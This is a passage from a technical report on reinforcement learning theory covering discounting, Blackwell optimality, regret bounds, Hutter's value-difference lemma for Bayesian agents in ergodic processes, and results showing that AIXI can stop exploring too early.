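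A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. Schneckenreither explains this with a classical expansion. As γ approaches 1, the unnormalised discounted value is close to ρ/(1 − γ) + b, where ρ is the average reward and b, the bias, is the extra reward from the starting state. Any difference in ρ therefore eventually outweighs the bias. If two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher bias has the higher discounted value once γ is close enough to 1. For example, the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, … both average 1, but their biases are 1/2 and −1/2, so only the policy that earns the first sequence is Blackwell-optimal.

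The threshold can be extremely close to 1. Consider an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or start a series of coin flips for a reward of −1. Twenty heads in a row take it to a state where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and any tail sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps trying, it reaches that state with probability 1, so trying maximises the average reward. But each attempt succeeds with a probability of about one in a million, so a discounted agent tries only if 1 − γ is below about one in a million. This example is a case of a construction in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). It needs 21 states, and each additional state roughly halves the limit on 1 − γ.

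The threshold can also be bounded from above, because it is a root of a polynomial whose degree and coefficients depend on the size of the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to prove that a sufficient γ can be computed for any finite process with rational probabilities and rewards. Their bound is very conservative. For two states, deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it is about 1 − 4 × 10^(−8). Allamigeon and colleagues tightened it by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials.

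All of these calculations require knowing the process, or at least its size, which an agent that is still learning may not know. If the two loops take L and 2L steps and give rewards of L and 4L, the threshold is 3^(−1/L), or 0.978 for L = 50 and 0.998 for L = 500. No single γ below 1 is enough for a class that contains all such pairs of loops. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make this objection to the usual advice to set γ close to 1, and add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable there. They recommend maximising the average reward directly. A discount function with a growing horizon also solves the problem in this example, because for every L, the weights of two rewards L steps apart eventually become nearly equal.

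### When the limit policy is useless

Blackwell's theorem requires finitely many states. In the waiting problem from the first section, where a single reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, an agent with geometric discounting that has waited k steps gains by waiting another if (k + 2)² is below 1/(1 − γ). The agent therefore waits 3 steps at γ = 0.95, 30 at γ = 0.999 and 315 at γ = 0.99999, where it collects 316/317. Although each of these agents does well, the limit of their policies as γ approaches 1 is to wait forever and receive nothing, because at any given step every agent with γ close enough to 1 is still waiting.

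Hutter finds the same result for an agent that maximises its average reward up to a known final step m. The agent waits until the end to collect its reward, so as m goes to infinity, the limit policy never collects it.

The number of steps waited is part of the state here, so there are infinitely many states. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that with countably many states, there may be no policy that achieves the optimal average reward, even among those that use the whole history. For example, if the waiting problem is changed so that the agent receives the collected amount again at every later step, it can achieve any average below 1 but never 1.

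Even with finitely many states, there may be no action that remains optimal as γ approaches 1 if the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent judges each policy by its worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs such a problem with two actions whose values cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1.

Optimal values often converge even when the policies do not. For deterministic control problems in continuous time, *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (2010) proves that the optimal discounted value converges uniformly over starting states as discounting vanishes if and only if the optimal average over a finite period does so as the period grows, and that the two limits are then equal. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, extends this to arbitrary weights on time steps, if the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights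 goes to zero. In the modified waiting problem, both optimal values tend to 1 although the limit policy earns 0, so an agent cannot choose a policy just by knowing that the optimal values agree.

### From discounted value to regret

The regret of a policy after m steps is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could have earned in those steps, minus what the policy itself earns in expectation. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero. This is a demanding standard because regret includes the reward lost through past mistakes, which asymptotic optimality leaves out. An agent that enters a trap at the first step loses a fixed amount at every later step.

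Leike and colleagues exclude traps by assuming that the environment is recoverable. Following some other policy instead of the optimal one for t − 1 steps can change the expected optimal value still available at time t. The environment is recoverable if the largest such change, over all policies, goes to zero as t grows. They prove that if the environment is recoverable, the discount function meets three conditions, and the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, then regret grows more slowly than m. Leike adds that the policy needs this optimality only in the true environment, not in every environment in the class.

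The proof compares the agent with a policy that maximises total reward over the first m steps. By recoverability, the two policies leave almost the same optimal value available at late times, and by optimality in mean the agent achieves almost all of it. From some time t_0 on, the comparison policy's discounted advantage is therefore below any chosen ε. An argument like Hutter's then turns this into a bound on the undiscounted total:

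regret after m steps ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × H_m(ε),

where H_m(ε) is the effective horizon at time m. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. If t_0 is 1,000, the bound is about 1,135 after 10,000 steps, or 11 percent of them, and about 11,000 after a million steps, or 1.1 percent. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, because nothing is known in general about t_0.

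Every weight in the discount function must be positive, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. A bandit with one lever that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives a reward of 1 shows what can go wrong without these conditions.

- **A weight is zero.** If all even steps have weight zero, an agent can pull the bad lever at every even step without losing any value. Its regret is m/2.
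- **The weights oscillate.** Suppose the weight at each even step t is positive but only 1/t of its neighbours' weight. The same policy now has a gap that goes to zero, and its regret is still m/2.
- **The horizon grows too fast.** Under the discount 1/(t ln² t), let the agent pull the bad lever from step t to step 2t − 1 for t = 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring each time. The gap at the start of such a stretch is about 0.08 at step 65,536 and 0.04 at the next one, and it goes to zero. But at the end of each stretch the agent has wasted about half of all its steps.

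Leike and colleagues also rule out horizons that grow exactly linearly, because a policy might keep exploring for a constant fraction of its current horizon. But under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), a policy would lose a constant share of the value in each such period, so the probability that a policy optimal in mean does this must go to zero. Linear growth therefore seems harmless. The proof still works if the comparison policy switches to the optimal discounted policy after step m.

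### Why recovery is hard under geometric discounting

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions on the discount function, but few environments are recoverable under it. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a good state and can move to a bad state, where it earns 0 and needs one step to return. The optimal value is 1 in the good state and γ in the bad one. At γ = 0.9 the difference is 0.1 however old the agent is, so it never goes to zero and the environment is not recoverable. For the difference to go to zero, an agent with a fixed horizon would have to recover faster and faster as it aged.

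With a growing horizon, the same detour loses the agent a shrinking fraction of the value. The fraction is 1/(t + 1) under 1/(t(t+1)), and about 1/(2√t) under e^(−√t)/√t, which is 0.5 percent at step 10,000. Leike and colleagues note that if the horizon grows without bound, every finite, weakly communicating Markov decision process is recoverable. Weakly communicating means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it leaves for good under every policy. Such a process is still recoverable if the agent observes the state only partially.

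The printer and mail loops show why the assumption is needed. At γ = 0.7, the optimal value is 0.43 at the fork but 1.51 halfway round the mail loop, where the reward of 20 is five steps away. The value still available depends on what the agent did before, so the environment is not recoverable. The theorem does not apply, and the optimal discounted policy loses an average of 1 per step forever. In a recoverable environment, the theorem guarantees that the optimal discounted policy has sublinear regret. Bandits are recoverable under any discount, because past pulls do not change the reward from the best lever.

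Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean, so the converse of the theorem is false. The bandit policy from the first section, which pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, has logarithmic regret, but its gap under geometric discounting does not converge to zero because the horizon is fixed. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), the gap at step 1,024 is about 0.0013, and the same policy is asymptotically optimal in this bandit.

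## A Bayesian agent in Markov decision processes where every mistake can be repaired

If an agent can undo every mistake and its horizon grows without bound, Bayes-optimal planning leads to optimal behavior in the long run. Hutter proved this in 2002 for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to any state. The proof shows that the Bayesian agent cannot lose much more than a simpler policy that learns by trial and error. It does not examine how the Bayesian agent explores.

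### Processes with a way back

In a finite Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Many authors require every policy to do so. Under Hutter's weaker definition, the agent may stay within some of the states indefinitely, but it can get from any state to any other, because a policy that keeps returning to two states must keep travelling between them. Every bandit is ergodic in this sense.

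Suppose that an agent works at site A, where each step yields a reward of 0.5. Site B is ten steps away, and the agent earns no reward while walking. Each step of work at B yields 0.9 in one possible environment and 0 in the other. The agent can walk back at any time, so both environments are ergodic. Its prior gives the first environment a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9.

If B is empty, the agent walks ten steps to get there, works one step for no reward and walks ten steps back. The wasted trip takes 21 steps, after which the agent is where it started and knows B's reward.

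Each of the two environments has an optimal policy that depends only on the state, at least without discounting or with geometric discounting. The mixture of the two is not a Markov decision process, because its forecast for B depends on whether the agent has ever worked there. A Bayes-optimal policy therefore generally depends on the whole history.

### The value-difference lemma

Let V*(ν) be the highest value that any policy achieves in environment ν, and let a policy's loss in ν be V*(ν) minus its own value there. Take any reference policy r, and write Δ(ν) for its loss in ν. Let b be the Bayes-optimal policy and L(ν) its loss. Hutter's lemma bounds the second loss by the first:

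L(ν) ≤ [the sum over ρ of w(ρ) · Δ(ρ)] / w(ν).

The proof has four steps.

1. No loss is negative, so a single term w(ν) · L(ν) is at most the sum of w(ρ) · L(ρ) over the whole class.
2. A policy's value in the mixture ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The sum in step 1 therefore equals the weighted average of V*(ρ) minus the value of b in ξ.
3. No policy has a higher value in ξ than b. Putting r in place of b can only make the difference in step 2 larger, and the result is the sum of w(ρ) · Δ(ρ).
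4. So w(ν) · L(ν) is at most the sum of w(ρ) · Δ(ρ). Dividing by w(ν) gives the lemma.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference policy loses 0.01 in both environments, so its average loss is 0.01. The Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, in the likelier environment and at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 in the less likely one. Its loss can reach the second bound. A policy that loses nothing in the likelier environment and 0.1 in the other also has an average loss of 0.01, so it may be Bayes-optimal if no policy has a lower average.

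The agent may thus concentrate its losses in environments it considers unlikely, but their weights limit how much it can lose there. Hutter derives a related result from the same averages. If another policy does 0.01 worse than the Bayes-optimal one in the likelier environment, it can do at most 0.09 better in the other.

The proof does not depend on what the environments are like or how the agent learns. It requires such a reference policy to exist, but the agent does not have to know it or be able to compute it.

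### Average reward over a known lifespan

Hutter first applies the lemma to agents without discounting. For each lifespan m, the Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected total reward over m steps. A sequence of policies, one for each m, is self-optimizing if its average reward per step approaches the optimal average in every environment of the class. Hutter proves that if any self-optimizing sequence exists for a class, the sequence of Bayes-optimal policies is also self-optimizing.

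For a finite class, this follows directly from the lemma. For a countably infinite class, we must also check that the reference policies' prior-weighted average loss goes to zero even if their losses in different environments do so at different speeds. Some finite set of environments holds at least 99 percent of the prior weight. Once m is large enough, the reference policies lose at most 0.01 per step in each of these environments. The remaining environments add at most 0.01 to the average, since no loss exceeds 1 per step, so the average is at most 0.02. The same argument gives any smaller positive bound, so the average goes to zero, and it still does after dividing by the constant w(μ).

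In the two-site example, let the reference policy visit B first and then stay at the better site. If the lifespan m is at least 23, this policy loses nothing when B is rich and 21 steps of reward, or 10.5, when B is empty. Its weighted loss is 9.45. By the lemma, a Bayes-optimal agent then loses at most 94.5 in total when B is rich, whatever its lifespan. An agent that stayed at A would lose 0.4m − 9 in that case. This exceeds 94.5 when m is at least 259, so every Bayes-optimal agent with such a lifespan visits B.

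The lemma also bounds the speed of learning. If the reference loses at most Δ(m) in every environment, the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most Δ(m)/w(μ) in the true environment μ. A small prior weight can make this bound very weak. When the bound shrinks like m^(−1/3), an agent that gave the true environment a weight of 0.001 instead of 1 needs a lifespan a billion times longer for the same guarantee. The true loss may be far smaller, but some dependence on the weight is unavoidable. If exactly one of N buttons gives a reward and each has weight 1/N, an agent that tries them in any fixed order presses N − 1 wrong buttons in the worst case.

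The theorem considers a separate agent for each m, rather than a single agent over time, and each agent knows in advance when its life will end. Hutter points out that an agent can perform very poorly if it moves its final step further away as it ages, for example to k² at step k. A discount function removes the final step without this problem.

### Posterior weights that change

The discounted version applies the lemma at every time t, starting from the history the agent has reached. Gaps in normalised value replace the losses, and the posterior weights at time t replace the prior weights. The Bayes-optimal agent's gap in the true environment μ is then at most the reference policy's posterior-weighted average gap divided by the posterior weight of μ.

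The bound now divides by the posterior weight of the true environment, which changes with time. If this weight could shrink to zero, the bound would be worthless even with an excellent reference policy. Hutter rules this out with a martingale argument, which concerns quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value.

The quantity is ξ(h)/μ(h), the probability of the observed history under the mixture divided by its probability under the true environment μ. By Bayes' rule it equals the prior weight of μ divided by its posterior weight, so it is large exactly when the posterior weight has fallen far below the prior weight. The lever from the first section pays with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.4 in B. Suppose A is true and both environments have equal prior weight. The ratio starts at 1. A payout lowers it to 0.75 and a failure raises it to 2. Since payouts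 have probability 0.8, the expected ratio after one pull is still 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.

In general, the expected next value may also be lower, if the mixture allows observations that are impossible under μ. A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that a non-negative quantity of this kind converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The posterior weight of the truth therefore stays above some positive number forever, although that number depends on chance. A standard inequality shows that the probability that the weight ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most 1/10, and for a hundredth it is at most 1/100.

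The weights of the other environments also change, and many individually unlikely environments might gain weight together. But by the same inequality, if a group of environments starts with a small enough total weight, then with high probability its total posterior weight stays small forever. The argument for infinite classes from the previous subsection therefore also works with posterior weights.

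The resulting theorem states that, for every countable class of environments, if there are reference policies whose gap goes to zero in every environment, then the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy goes to zero with probability 1 in the true environment. The reference policy may be different at each t, and these policies need not form a single plan. But they must do well from the histories that the Bayesian agent produces. Since those histories are hard to describe in advance, one usually proves that the policies do well from all histories. This is why the discounted definition of a self-optimizing policy requires convergence on every history.

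### How to learn an ergodic process

The remaining step is to find a reference policy. Hutter uses a crude one that acts at random for k₀ steps, counts how often each action led from each state to each other state, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if these frequencies were the true probabilities.

In an ergodic process with S states, some path of at most S − 1 moves leads from any state to any other. If there are A actions and p is the smallest positive transition probability, a random policy completes such a path with probability at least (p/A)^(S−1). The expected number of observations of each possible transition therefore grows in proportion to k₀, and the error in the estimated frequencies shrinks like 1/√k₀.

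Over a lifespan of m steps, the random phase adds an average loss of at most k₀/m per step, and the estimation error adds a loss proportional to 1/√k₀. Choosing k₀ = m^(2/3) makes both of order m^(−1/3). For a million steps, k₀ is 10,000 steps of random actions. But the constants can be enormous. With five states, two actions and p = 0.1, the argument guarantees only one expected observation of a given transition in about 16 million steps.

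Small errors in the frequencies must also lead to small errors in value, and Hutter relies on this step without a full proof. It would fail if the agent could mistake a rare exit for no exit. If the agent leaves a state with no reward with probability 0.001 per step, it stays there for a thousand steps on average, but if the exit probability were zero, it would stay forever. This problem disappears in the long run because an impossible transition always has frequency zero and a possible one eventually occurs. Once every possible transition has occurred, the estimated process allows exactly the same moves as the true one, and the long-run average reward of each fixed policy varies continuously with the probabilities.

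Better reference policies give better rates. Leike cites an algorithm by Auer and colleagues whose regret after t steps is at most of order dS√(At), up to logarithmic factors, where the diameter d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The algorithm's loss per step therefore shrinks like 1/√m, so a lifespan 100 times longer reduces it tenfold, compared with about 4.6-fold at a rate of m^(−1/3). By the lemma, the Bayes-optimal agent also achieves this faster rate for a finite class of ergodic processes, whereas Hutter states only m^(−1/3) for it.

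### The same trip with a fixed and a growing horizon

Under discounting, the exploration phase starts at time t and must take up a vanishing share of the remaining value as t grows. Hutter requires the ratio of successive discount weights, γ_{t+1}/γ_t, to tend to 1, so that any fixed number of steps takes up a share of the remaining weight that tends to zero. The reference policy can then lengthen its exploration phase with t, slowly enough that this share still tends to zero, and its estimates become exact in the limit. Geometric discounting fails the condition because its ratio is always γ < 1.

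In the two-site example, one agent uses γ = 0.99 and another uses the discount 1/(t(t+1)). The first agent's half-weight horizon is always 69 steps, and the second's is t steps at age t. The table compares leaving for B at step t with staying at A forever, for an agent that has not yet been to B.

| Step t | γ = 0.99: loss if B is empty | γ = 0.99: expected gain from leaving | 1/(t(t+1)): loss if B is empty | 1/(t(t+1)): expected gain from leaving |
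|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | −0.054 | 0.087 | −0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | −0.054 | 0.010 | +0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | −0.054 | 0.001 | +0.039 |

At step 100 both agents stay, for much the same reason. The first agent faces the same calculation at every later step, so it never leaves. If B is rich, the agent's gap stays at 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.5, or about 0.314. Like the bandit player who settles on the worse arm, it never switches to the better option, although it could correct any mistake within 21 steps.

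For the second agent, leaving has a higher value than staying forever from step 239 on. The agent waits until step 487 to leave because a wasted trip loses less value the later it starts. If B is empty, the trip loses 0.02 in value, and the gap closes when the agent is back at A.

The lemma shows that this agent must eventually leave A, and we don't need to calculate its best departure time to see this. We can choose a reference policy that visits B immediately and returns if B is empty. At late times this policy loses nothing if B is rich and 10.5/(t + 21) if B is empty. The agent learns nothing about B while it stays at A, so its weights remain at 0.1 for rich and 0.9 for empty, and its gap if B is rich is at most 94.5/(t + 21). At step 200 this bound is 0.43 and the agent's actual gap is 0.20. The bound goes to zero as t grows, but the gap of an agent that meant to stay forever would approach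 0.4.

At γ = 0.99 no reference policy satisfies the theorem's premise. After a history in which the agent has always stayed at A, a policy that leaves at once loses 0.095 if B is empty, and one that never leaves loses 0.314 if B is rich. Delaying the trip, or choosing at random whether to make it, reduces one loss only by increasing the other. Every policy that continues from this history is at least 0.073 below the optimum in one of the two environments.

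A fixed horizon is an even greater obstacle when rewards or transitions are noisy, because one visit is no longer enough to learn them. Estimating a frequency to within about 0.01 takes about 10,000 observations. At γ = 0.99, only about 2 × 10^(−44) of the discount weight is left after that many steps. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), an agent that starts these 10,000 steps at step one million uses up about 1 percent of its remaining weight.

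Learning is still possible in ergodic processes under geometric discounting. Leike cites a bound that Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2012 for another algorithm. For any fixed ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm is more than ε below the optimal discounted value in only a finite number of steps, and the bound on this number is proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), up to logarithmic factors. Such an algorithm tries B early, so it never produces the history on which every policy does badly. It makes tests that a Bayes-optimal agent would skip because, by its own beliefs, they sacrifice too much reward.

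### Which classes the theorem covers

Hutter concludes that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing (strongly asymptotically optimal, in the terms of the first section) for every finite or countable class of ergodic processes if γ_{t+1}/γ_t tends to 1. Earlier policies with this property were hand-crafted, while earlier Bayesian policies had a lifespan chosen in advance or a fixed horizon. As far as Hutter knew, the result was new even for bandits.

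A discount such as e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows more slowly than t, also meets the conditions of the theorem by Leike and colleagues on recoverable environments. With such a discount, the Bayes-optimal agent has sublinear regret as well.

The restriction to countable classes comes from the division by w(μ). If the prior spreads its weight continuously over all transition probabilities, each process has weight zero and the lemma gives no bound. Admitting only rational probabilities avoids this problem, since they are countable but come arbitrarily close to any others. Hutter also expected most of the results to hold in some form for continuous classes, under mild conditions. Seven years later, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) still listed the extension to continuous mixtures as future work.

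The same paper extends the average-reward result to environments whose next observation depends on the last n steps instead of only the last one. Treating the last n steps as the state turns such an environment into an ordinary Markov decision process, provided it is stationary and ergodic. The number of states grows exponentially with n. With two actions and four possible observations, each step has 8 possible combinations, so n = 3 gives 512 states.

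Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary, since a Bayesian agent that can recover from its mistakes does not have to be able to revisit every state. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* uses a weaker condition called value-stability. Roughly, this means that however badly the agent acts in its first k steps, some policy can return to the best average reward with an extra loss that is small compared with k. Every finite ergodic process meets this condition, and so do some environments that are not finite Markov decision processes.

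### Letting γ approach 1

Learning theorists often keep geometric discounting instead, measure value only from the first step, and let γ approach 1. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose loss from the first step goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

If some family of policies learns a countable class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policies also learn it, for any prior that gives every environment a positive weight. The proof again uses the value-difference lemma. The first family's loss goes to zero in each environment, so its average loss over the prior also goes to zero, by the same argument as for long lifespans. For each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy's loss in environment μ is at most this average divided by w(μ), so it goes to zero too. The proof considers only the first step, so it needs only prior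 weights and no martingale.

A countable class of environments is learnable if all its finite subsets are. To construct a policy for the whole class, we number the environments. For each γ, we find the largest n up to 1/(1 − γ) for which the policy that learns the first n environments loses at most 1/n in each of them, and we use that policy. As γ approaches 1, n grows without bound, so every environment is eventually among the first n.

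Ergodic processes are learnable because, as γ approaches 1, the agent can explore for an unboundedly growing number of steps k₀ while the share of the initial value this takes up goes to zero. That share is 1 − γ^k₀, and it vanishes if k₀ grows more slowly than 1/(1 − γ). In the two-site example, agents with γ below about 0.996 never visit B, and agents with a higher γ leave for B at the first step. An agent loses 0.010 on a wasted trip at γ = 0.999 and 0.001 at γ = 0.9999.

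This guarantee applies to a sequence of agents, each with a higher discount factor γ than the last, rather than to a single agent over time. The agent with γ = 0.99 could have a gap of 0.314 at every step without violating it. The guarantee also barely restricts what any given agent does at late steps, because those steps have so little weight when discounted from the start.

In another respect, learnability is the stricter standard because it includes the loss from entering a trap at the first step. Some classes with traps are therefore not learnable by any family of policies.

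Hutter notes in the 2006 paper that an agent would be inconsistent if it combined the two routes by raising γ as it ages, because the new weights are not a rescaled copy of the old ones.

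## A universal Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The guarantee for ergodic processes applies to an agent whose class contains only ergodic processes. Such an agent assumes that no single action can have permanent consequences, and an agent meant for every kind of problem cannot assume this. The standard model of a general agent is AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains every computable environment. Whatever its prior, and under every computable discount function, AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments, and with some priors it may never explore at all. Hutter had expected it to become optimal in the long run.

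### AIXI and Hutter's conjecture

AIXI's prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. A 10-bit shortest program gives a starting weight of about 0.001, and a 100-bit one gives about 10^(−30). Every computable environment has a positive weight, so on-policy convergence holds in all of them. AIXI is not computable, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment.

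This length also depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. For pure prediction, a poor choice of machine causes only some extra errors at the start. A translator of fixed length turns programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to any program's length. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, its total number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence.

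Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). AIXI considers such a large class of environments that one might hope it would not stop too soon. Hutter conjectured that it is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

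### A detour as long as the horizon

Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike's thesis restates the theorem for any class that contains all computable environments and any prior that gives each of them positive weight. For every such Bayes-optimal agent, there is an environment in which the gap is 1/2 at every step from some time on, so the agent fails all three definitions of asymptotic optimality.

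The proof uses an environment that adjusts to the agent's horizon, so it assumes that a program can compute the discount function, and hence the effective horizon at any time. All the discount functions in this report's first table meet this condition.

In the environment μ, the agent starts at home and receives a reward of 1/2 for every step it stays there. If it leaves at time t, it takes an n-step detour that gives no reward and leads back home. Here n is the effective horizon at time t for ε = 1/t, so the detour uses up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. At step 10,000, the detour takes 180 steps under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, and about 100 million steps under the discount 1/(t(t+1)). The agent always gets home, so the environment has no trap, but by then hardly any of the value it had at departure is left.

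Suppose the agent left home infinitely often. Each time it leaves, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. The agent's own estimate of this value approaches the true value by on-policy convergence, so the estimate would have to fall towards zero at these departures.

But the estimate cannot fall that far. Because μ is the true environment and is deterministic, it assigns probability 1 to everything the agent observes, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Staying home in μ earns 1/2 forever, so the best value in the mixture is always at least w(μ)/2. If w(μ) is 0.01, the agent expects at least 0.005 whenever it leaves, while the true value of leaving at step 1,000 is at most 0.001. The agent can make such an error only finitely many times, so after some time T it always stays home.

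Suppose a second environment is identical to μ up to time T, but leaving home at any later time gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. This environment is computable because its program only has to contain the number T, not a general method for finding it. The agent observes the same things as in μ, so it also stays home and receives 1/2 per step forever, when it could have received 1.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent eventually stops exploring because its current reward is high enough that it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. What it learned before T was correct at the time, but it misses the later change because it no longer explores.

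A growing horizon does not help here because Orseau's detour gets longer with it. It did help the agent in the last section, whose trip between two sites had a fixed length. The self-optimizing theorem, which covered the two-site example, does not apply to this class because no policies approach the optimum from every history in all of the class's environments.

### One failed trial

The proof does not show when exploration ends, but we can calculate this in a smaller example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment ν_i, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i on. In one further environment, ν_∞, action 1 always gives 0. The agent assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to ν_∞ and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each ν_i, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the weights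 of the ν_i add up to 1/2. Time starts at step 0, and the discount is geometric with γ = 0.9.

At first, exploring is worthwhile. With probability 1/4 the true environment is ν_0, where action 1 pays from the start. Trying it once at step 0 and returning to action 0 after a failure is worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives no reward. This rules out every ν_i with i up to 100. The remaining ν_i had a total prior weight of 1/204, and ν_∞ had 1/2, so the posterior weight of ν_∞ is 102/103. The other 1/103 is the posterior probability that action 1 will ever give a reward.

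Consider another trial at any later step. If the true environment is ν_∞, the agent loses one step and can get at most 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In the other environments it can get at most 1. The trial is therefore worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. This bound holds for every policy that begins with a trial, including policies that plan further trials. The posterior stays at 102/103 while the agent takes action 0, so exploration has ended for good. If the true environment is ν_1000, the agent's gap is 1/2 at every step from step 1,000 on.

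Exploration can also end much earlier. After a failure at step t, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is 1/(t + 3). The agent stops trying action 1 once this probability is below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), the threshold from the safe-action example in the first section. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, so any failure at step 9 or later is the last, and the agent makes at most ten failed trials. At γ = 0.99, any failure at step 99 or later is the last.

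In this example, a growing horizon solves the problem. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), a trial at step n uses up a share 1/(n + 1) of the remaining value. If the last failure was at step s, the probability that action 1 has started to yield reward by step n is (n − s)/((n + 2)(s + 3)). One more trial is better than staying with action 0 forever as soon as n exceeds 2s + 3. After a failure at step 100, this happens at step 204. An agent with this discount never permanently stops trying action 1, so it eventually finds out if action 1 has started to yield reward. It is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for this small class, but AIXI's class also contains Orseau's environments, where trials get longer with the horizon.

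### A prior that punishes every departure

In these examples the agent explores for a while before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a suitable prior can prevent AIXI from exploring at all. They call it the dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy as if it were dogma, expecting a bad outcome if it deviates.

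Take any computable policy π, any mixture ξ over all computable environments, and a small number ε > 0. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = [1/(1 + ε)] · ν + [ε/(1 + ε)] · ξ.

Leike and Hutter use the weights 1/2 and ε/2, which give the same result after rescaling. Every computable environment still has a positive weight in ξ′, at least ε/(1 + ε) times its old weight, so an agent that plans with ξ′ is still a version of AIXI.

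As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so by Bayes' rule the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). The agent may learn a great deal about the rewards of π, but each environment it considers has a counterpart in ν that penalizes departures from π, and the agent's observations support both equally.

After any history h consistent with π, following π has the same value, V_ξ(π | h), in ν and in the old mixture ξ, and so also in the new mixture. Departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If V_ξ(π | h) is above ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

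At ε = 0.1, the punishing environment ν has a weight of 0.909, so departing from π is worth at most 0.091. Suppose that π always pulls lever A, which pays 0.15 every time, while lever B pays 1 every time. The agent learns that lever A pays 0.15. If its estimate never falls below 0.1 while it learns this, it pulls lever A forever and earns 0.85 less than it could at every step. A single pull of lever B would pay 1 and reduce the weight of ν to zero.

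The threshold ε is only a sufficient condition for staying. If lever A pays 0.05 and the old mixture values the best alternative at 0.5, departing is worth 0.5 × 0.091 = 0.045, so the agent stays. If the old mixture values the alternative at 0.9, departing is worth 0.082, and the agent departs.

| ε | Weight of the punishing environment | Most that departing can be worth | Extra program length (bits) |
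|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10 |

The last column gives Leike and Hutter's bound on how many bits the change of machine adds to a program written for the original one. Four extra bits would make almost no difference to a predictor, but they can prevent an agent from ever discovering the better lever, because the agent never makes the observations that would correct its prior.

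### What becomes of AIXI's optimality

With a small enough ε, the agent's value comes arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment. After some number of steps k, less than 1 percent of the initial discount weight is left. This takes 90 steps under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, and 100 steps under the discount 1/(t(t+1)). Only finitely many histories are possible up to step k, and π has positive value in ξ after each of them, so ε can be set below all these values. The agent then follows π for the first k steps, and whatever it does afterwards changes its initial value by less than 0.01. So for any computable policy, even a very bad one, some version of AIXI has almost exactly the same value.

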